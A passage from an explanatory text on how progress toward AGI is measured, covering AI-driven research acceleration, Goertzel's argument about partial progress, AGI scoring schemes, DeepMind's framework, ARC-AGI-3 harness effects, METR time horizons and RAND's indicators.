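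Even 9% is probably too high, because it measures the gain in people's work, not in research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share is a fair guide to how much labour matters, a fourfold gain in labour increases total research effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4), or about 3% per point.

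But 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, and the latest return is what matters for the future. If staff productivity really doubled between the last two polls at Anthropic, and the models gained fewer than about five index points in between, the recent return was above 15%. The polls are too unreliable to show whether productivity did double. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

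Even if AI starts to accelerate its own development, the acceleration may not last. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that step's compute by a factor of ten would reduce the total to 55%, and eliminating the step would reduce it to 50%. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop at a twofold gain, unless AI learned to improve the first step as well. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Higher revenue could prolong a growth spurt by paying for more chips, but data centres take much longer to build than software.

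The acceleration could also be real without leading to general intelligence. AI learns fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. An AI that improved rapidly at such tasks could make its own training algorithms much more efficient without getting much better at managing a project or judging which research is worth doing. The doubling METR found was on easily checked tasks, so it is weaker evidence about AGI than about AI research.

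To do better, Cunningham and colleagues say they would need the companies to disclose how they divide research budgets between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest that a laboratory could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and computing and see which get further, though that would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

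## Testing general ability directly

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled came mostly from tasks whose answers are easy to check, and these are a small part of what people can do. A funder would rather have a test of general ability, with a score that rises towards 100% as a system gets closer to AGI. Researchers have built several such tests since 2025, although Goertzel had given a reason years earlier to think that none of them could work.

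### Why partial progress might be invisible

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) described a problem they had met while working on OpenCog. There are reasonable tests for a finished AGI, such as passing for a human in a text conversation or getting through university like any other student, but nobody had a convincing test for a system that was 25% or 50% of the way there. They considered testing whether a system could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, answer questions about a story, or learn any video game by playing it. Some researchers thought each of these tasks captured the central problem, while others thought a special-purpose program could fake it. The only way to find out whether one could was for many people to spend years trying to write it.

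Their explanation has two premises. The first is that any AGI depends on cognitive synergy, as Goertzel thought OpenCog would. Suppose an AGI needs ten components. With all ten it has human-level ability, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. (The number ten was only an illustration, and they thought different sets of parts might work.)

The second premise is that for any single task, somebody can write a program that is simpler than six of those components and does the task better. This might be so because, as Goertzel and Wigmore had seen, a component that has to cooperate with nine others takes more work to build than one that runs alone, so the builders of an unfinished AGI put work into flexibility they can't use yet.

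If both premises are true, a half-built AGI scores close to zero on every test and loses to a much cheaper program. The argument needs both. If only the first premise were true, an unfinished AGI would still score badly, but a good score from another project would be some evidence of progress towards AGI. If only the second were true, a funder could still compare the unfinished system with earlier versions, as a teacher can follow a child's progress at chess even though any chess program would beat the child.

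Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". This has a serious drawback, because poor test results, like the percentage of a design that has been built, would be almost no help to a funder until most of the money had been spent. They insisted that they weren't trying to avoid tests and would celebrate if somebody found a good one. That is believable, since a good intermediate result would have helped them raise money, but a team with a worthless design could use the same argument.

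### The replies in 2011

Russell Wallace, on a mailing list about AGI, thought that researchers should test for generality with many different tests, because a single test can't show how many other things a system can do. Goertzel replied that somebody then has to decide how much each test counts, and different weights would rank different systems first. A bundle of specialised programs could also beat any AGI that wasn't already fairly advanced.

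He was equally doubtful about borrowing intelligence tests from psychology. A good score on verbal analogies is weaker evidence of general ability in a program than in a person, because people who are good at analogies tend to be good at many other things, while the program may be good at nothing else.

Another reader, Tom Michael, who assessed people with brain injuries, recognised the difficulty. Planning depends on several mental processes working together, so a patient who plans badly could have damage to any of them. Michael wanted simpler tasks that would isolate each process, but saw that these would also be the easiest for a special-purpose program to perform.

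Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, suggested looking at how a system had learned. A machine that made coffee would interest him only if the same machine had a history of picking up simpler skills first. Goertzel pointed out that a cheat could program in the finished skill and reveal it in stages. (A funder could guard against this by choosing the skill after the builders have handed over the system.)

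Goertzel suggested giving each system a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watching it learn them. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve suddenly and make steady progress after that. The sudden improvement would be the "AGI Sputnik" he had hoped for.

Language models have since weakened the first premise. Some of their abilities appeared abruptly, but their overall range has grown over several years, with plenty of measurable progress. A design made of separate parts, like OpenCog's, could still behave as Goertzel and Wigmore expected, but their suggestion that the difficulty was intrinsic to general intelligence now looks too strong.

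### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests designed for people, an approach Goertzel had warned against. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who was Lenat's last co-author, and Jaan Tallinn, who had once vouched for the Singularity Institute.

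To make this measurable, the definition takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and gives each of them ten points. Psychologists developed the theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, from more than a century of research on which abilities tend to go together in people.

| Ability, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
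| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning has two points for deduction, four for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong"). GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, with full marks for deduction, understanding other people's beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation.

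Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Because the definition lists such tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, anybody can try them on a new model by hand, and a developer can't train a model on the answers. But two assessors might mark the same model differently.

GPT-5's zero for storing memories is the most informative entry. The model could use information from the current conversation, but the test also measures whether a system can learn something new and still remember it days later.

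GPT-5's score of 57% is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but no theory requires them. GPT-5 would score 67% if mathematics counted double and memory storage counted for nothing, and 47% if those two weights were swapped. The score also doesn't measure how much of the work is done, since the last few points could take longer than all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation, so a system at 100% might not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter.

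### What an average hides

An average treats a strength in one ability as if it could make up for a weakness in another. A hypothetical system that scores 70% in eight abilities and 5% in the other two has an average of 57%, the same as a system that scores 57% in all ten. But the first system may be useless for any job that needs one of its two weak abilities.

Other kinds of average penalise unevenness. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean, which penalises unevenness more heavily, divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

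| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% in all ten abilities | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 70% in eight, 5% in two | 57% | 41% | 19% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all three as cases of one formula:

score = (average of each ability's score raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average and with *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, and as *p* approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean. Instead of choosing one value, Fourati calculates the score for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (The ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58% in this paper, a point higher than in the table above.)

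The 24% warrants caution because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. Any zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which is arbitrary but strongly affects the result. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead, its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 39% and its overall score from 24% to roughly 36%. No existing memory test is precise enough to distinguish 1% from zero.

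Fourati also recalculates GPT-5's results from the published ability scores, raising only the memory storage score, to 30%. The ordinary average rises by three points, to 60%, but the stricter measure more than doubles, to about 54%. This matches the pattern Goertzel predicted, in which little progress is visible until the missing part is added, and then there is a jump. But here the jump comes from the formula, and would happen even if the better memory did nothing for the system's other abilities.

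Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. This is weak support, since a single kind of puzzle can't show whether ten abilities are in balance. Within months, other models were scoring 70% and 85% on those puzzles.

The right average depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. A model that can't store memories can keep notes in a file and read them back, which helps with a shopping list but less with learning a craft. Researchers could test this by giving systems with different strengths and weaknesses the same real jobs and seeing which weaknesses stop them. Until then, looking at all ten scores is safer than looking at any average of them.

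### Comparing systems with people

The March 2026 framework from Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind does not give a single total score. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowing what you know and don't know, which Cyc lacked when Pratt questioned it. Executive functions include planning and resisting distractions. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

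An evaluation would have three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that nobody can train on them, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent body check both tasks and results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. The testers work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

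The second stage, giving people the same tests, is the main improvement on an AGI score. Without people's results, a reader can't tell whether 70% on a reasoning test is very good or very poor.

Under the framework, a system that scores below the median person on any of the ten faculties would have a significant weakness. A system that scores above the median on all ten could match at least half the sample in each, but very few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it (½ to the tenth power). They are related, so the true share is larger, but most adults would still fail. A system could therefore be as capable overall as a typical person and still have a significant weakness.

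Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. They also found too few good tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. So DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, offered $200,000 to people who could design some. Entrants had a month, from 17 March to 16 April.

### What the Kaggle contest produced

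*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry on the executive-functions track in which models had to draw up staff rotas. A standard optimisation program, OR-Tools, finds the best possible rota, and each model is scored from 0 to 100 on how close it comes. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots, and the models did much worse on the larger ones.

| Model | Small problems | Medium | Large |
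|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Average of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

This is more useful than a pass or fail because it shows where each model's planning breaks down. The models' ranking also changes with difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 was the weakest of these four on small and medium problems but second on large ones, so a tester who stopped at medium problems would have misjudged it.

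The test also fits Goertzel and Wigmore's second premise, because OR-Tools gets full marks every time and has no general intelligence. A model that could run programs might use OR-Tools to solve the problem. The results are informative only because the models are general systems whose builders presumably hadn't trained them for rotas, and you can't tell that from a score alone. Human scores would also help in interpreting the results, since hardly anybody could fill 3,360 slots well by hand.

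Other entrants invented new tasks. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a team that won a prize on the same track described its work as "designing games" for language models. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that competitors called one of the four grand-prize entries "blatant AI slop". Nobody has confirmed this, and an AI could write a good test. But a month-long contest can't replace the independent checks and human samples in DeepMind's plan.

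DeepMind added another kind of test in November. Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a set of 544 prompts that measures reliability. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that the questions are simple and everyday, but a model has to get them right every time rather than once. This is much harder than it looks, because a model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time would get only about 60% of the questions right on all ten of ten attempts.

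### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the test Goertzel proposed in 2011. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. According to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind it, the games reward learning on the spot, exploring efficiently and setting one's own goals. People find them easy and even fun.

In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's paper introducing the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra got two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

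The difference lies in the *harness*, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. For the lower score, ARC Prize used its standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models. For the higher score, it used a harness with OpenAI's features for managing context, the material available to the model at any moment. A long game produces more material than a model can easily use, so what the harness keeps, shortens or drops can affect the score.

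Both scores are real. For comparing Astra with Claude, the better figure is 62.7%, which ARC Prize itself treats as the like-for-like score. Someone deciding what to do with OpenAI's product may care more about 99.9%. A newspaper reader who saw both scores on the same day could easily have mistaken the difference between them for rapid progress in AI.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers never use the bare model. The drawback is that a model then seems more intelligent whenever the software around it improves, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

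The harness can matter for small models too. A small open-source model won first place in ARC Prize's first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3. It plays by writing and running short Python programs, as if each game were a coding problem. Some of the ingenuity in such an entry comes from the people who thought of playing that way. Testers could estimate how much comes from the model by using the unchanged harness on tasks its designers had never seen.

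The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months looks like the jump Goertzel predicted, on the kind of test he had in mind. The models may have crossed some threshold of general ability, or companies may have trained them on similar games once ARC Prize had published examples. The scores don't show which explanation is right. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even with a score of 99.9%.

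### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of task a system can complete, so in principle it has no upper limit.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually do well on tasks that take people minutes and worse on longer ones, so METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

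Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours. On the same curve, its 80% horizon is only about an hour and 40 minutes. These hours are how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much faster. A company couldn't leave this model alone with four-hour tasks and rely on the results, since it fails half of them.

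| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction two months later would lower the recent ones by up to 20%. In the January data, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

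The last row gives only a lower bound. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs many tasks that the model fails and many that it completes, and it has too few long tasks.

If a model completes five of ten tasks that take about 16 hours each, its horizon is 16 hours. If it completes seven, its horizon is 27 hours, assuming a curve as steep as the one above. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete seven or more about one time in six, so luck alone could add 11 hours to the estimate.

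METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $16,000, and having three people attempt each of 50 such tasks would cost $2.4 million. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would go from 16 hours to 160 in about 13 months, and the new tasks would soon be too short as well.

A month of real work usually involves vague instructions, other people and a goal that changes halfway through. A task that a program can mark automatically has to leave most of that out, so even a horizon of 160 hours would be better evidence about well-specified software projects than about most jobs.

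### RAND's five indicators

Other tests have become less useful in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had 86.4%, and many later models scored so close together in the high 80s that their results hardly distinguished them. Some of the progress may not have been real. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text correctly 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen the questions in training.

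In an April 2026 report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to follow several kinds of evidence at once. Language models did most of the drafting, and people directed, checked and revised the report.

| Area | What to watch | The question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Tests that memorising can't solve | Are current methods enough for AGI? |
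| Automation of AI research | The share of research tasks AI does, and whether it finds new directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and use beyond trial projects | How fast does ability change the economy? |
| Investment in compute | The cost of training runs, and whether ability still rises with it | Are returns diminishing? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Performance in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operations | Can AI act on dangerous knowledge? |

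Each area makes up for a weakness in another. Good test scores with no effect on productivity might mean that the tests are too narrow, or that firms are slow to change. Rising investment without rising ability would suggest a bubble.

The answers in the table went out of date quickly, though the five questions have held up better. The table lists ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as tests on which models are well below experts, but another chapter already records a score of about 85% on ARC-AGI-2. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"

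*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an earlier list written around the start of 2025, also considers its indicators together. It describes a slow path and a fast path to AI that could replace people in 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, AI would become more reliable, handle tasks without clear right answers and work independently for hours. Data centre spending would keep growing, and at least one fundamental breakthrough would arrive each year. Most of these signs would be visible in 2025 and nearly all in 2026.

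Spending has grown, and models have become superhuman at some kinds of mathematics. People disagree about whether models handle messy tasks well and whether there has been a breakthrough since. But the list commits its author to dates, and to accepting that slow progress on several indicators would be strong evidence against AGI arriving early.

Sarma and colleagues warn against turning indicators into "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single event changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their significance once a system crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

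False alarms are another reason for caution. If each of the five indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%. If a government acts only when three or more indicators go off, the chance of a false alarm falls below 1%, but the government may react later to a real change. The errors may not be independent, though, since one overrated model could set off several alarms together.

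Supporters of trip wires could draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. If people always explain away a threshold after AI has crossed it, that is a good argument for deciding on the response beforehand. Sarma and colleagues want governments to agree on concrete triggers, but for a reassessment rather than a fixed response. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

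METR can't yet measure the first because its tasks are too short. The second depends on what "substantially" means. By Anthropic's index for August 2026, the company was about halfway to the trigger if only work that Claude led counts, and well past it if large pieces of work done under close direction also count.
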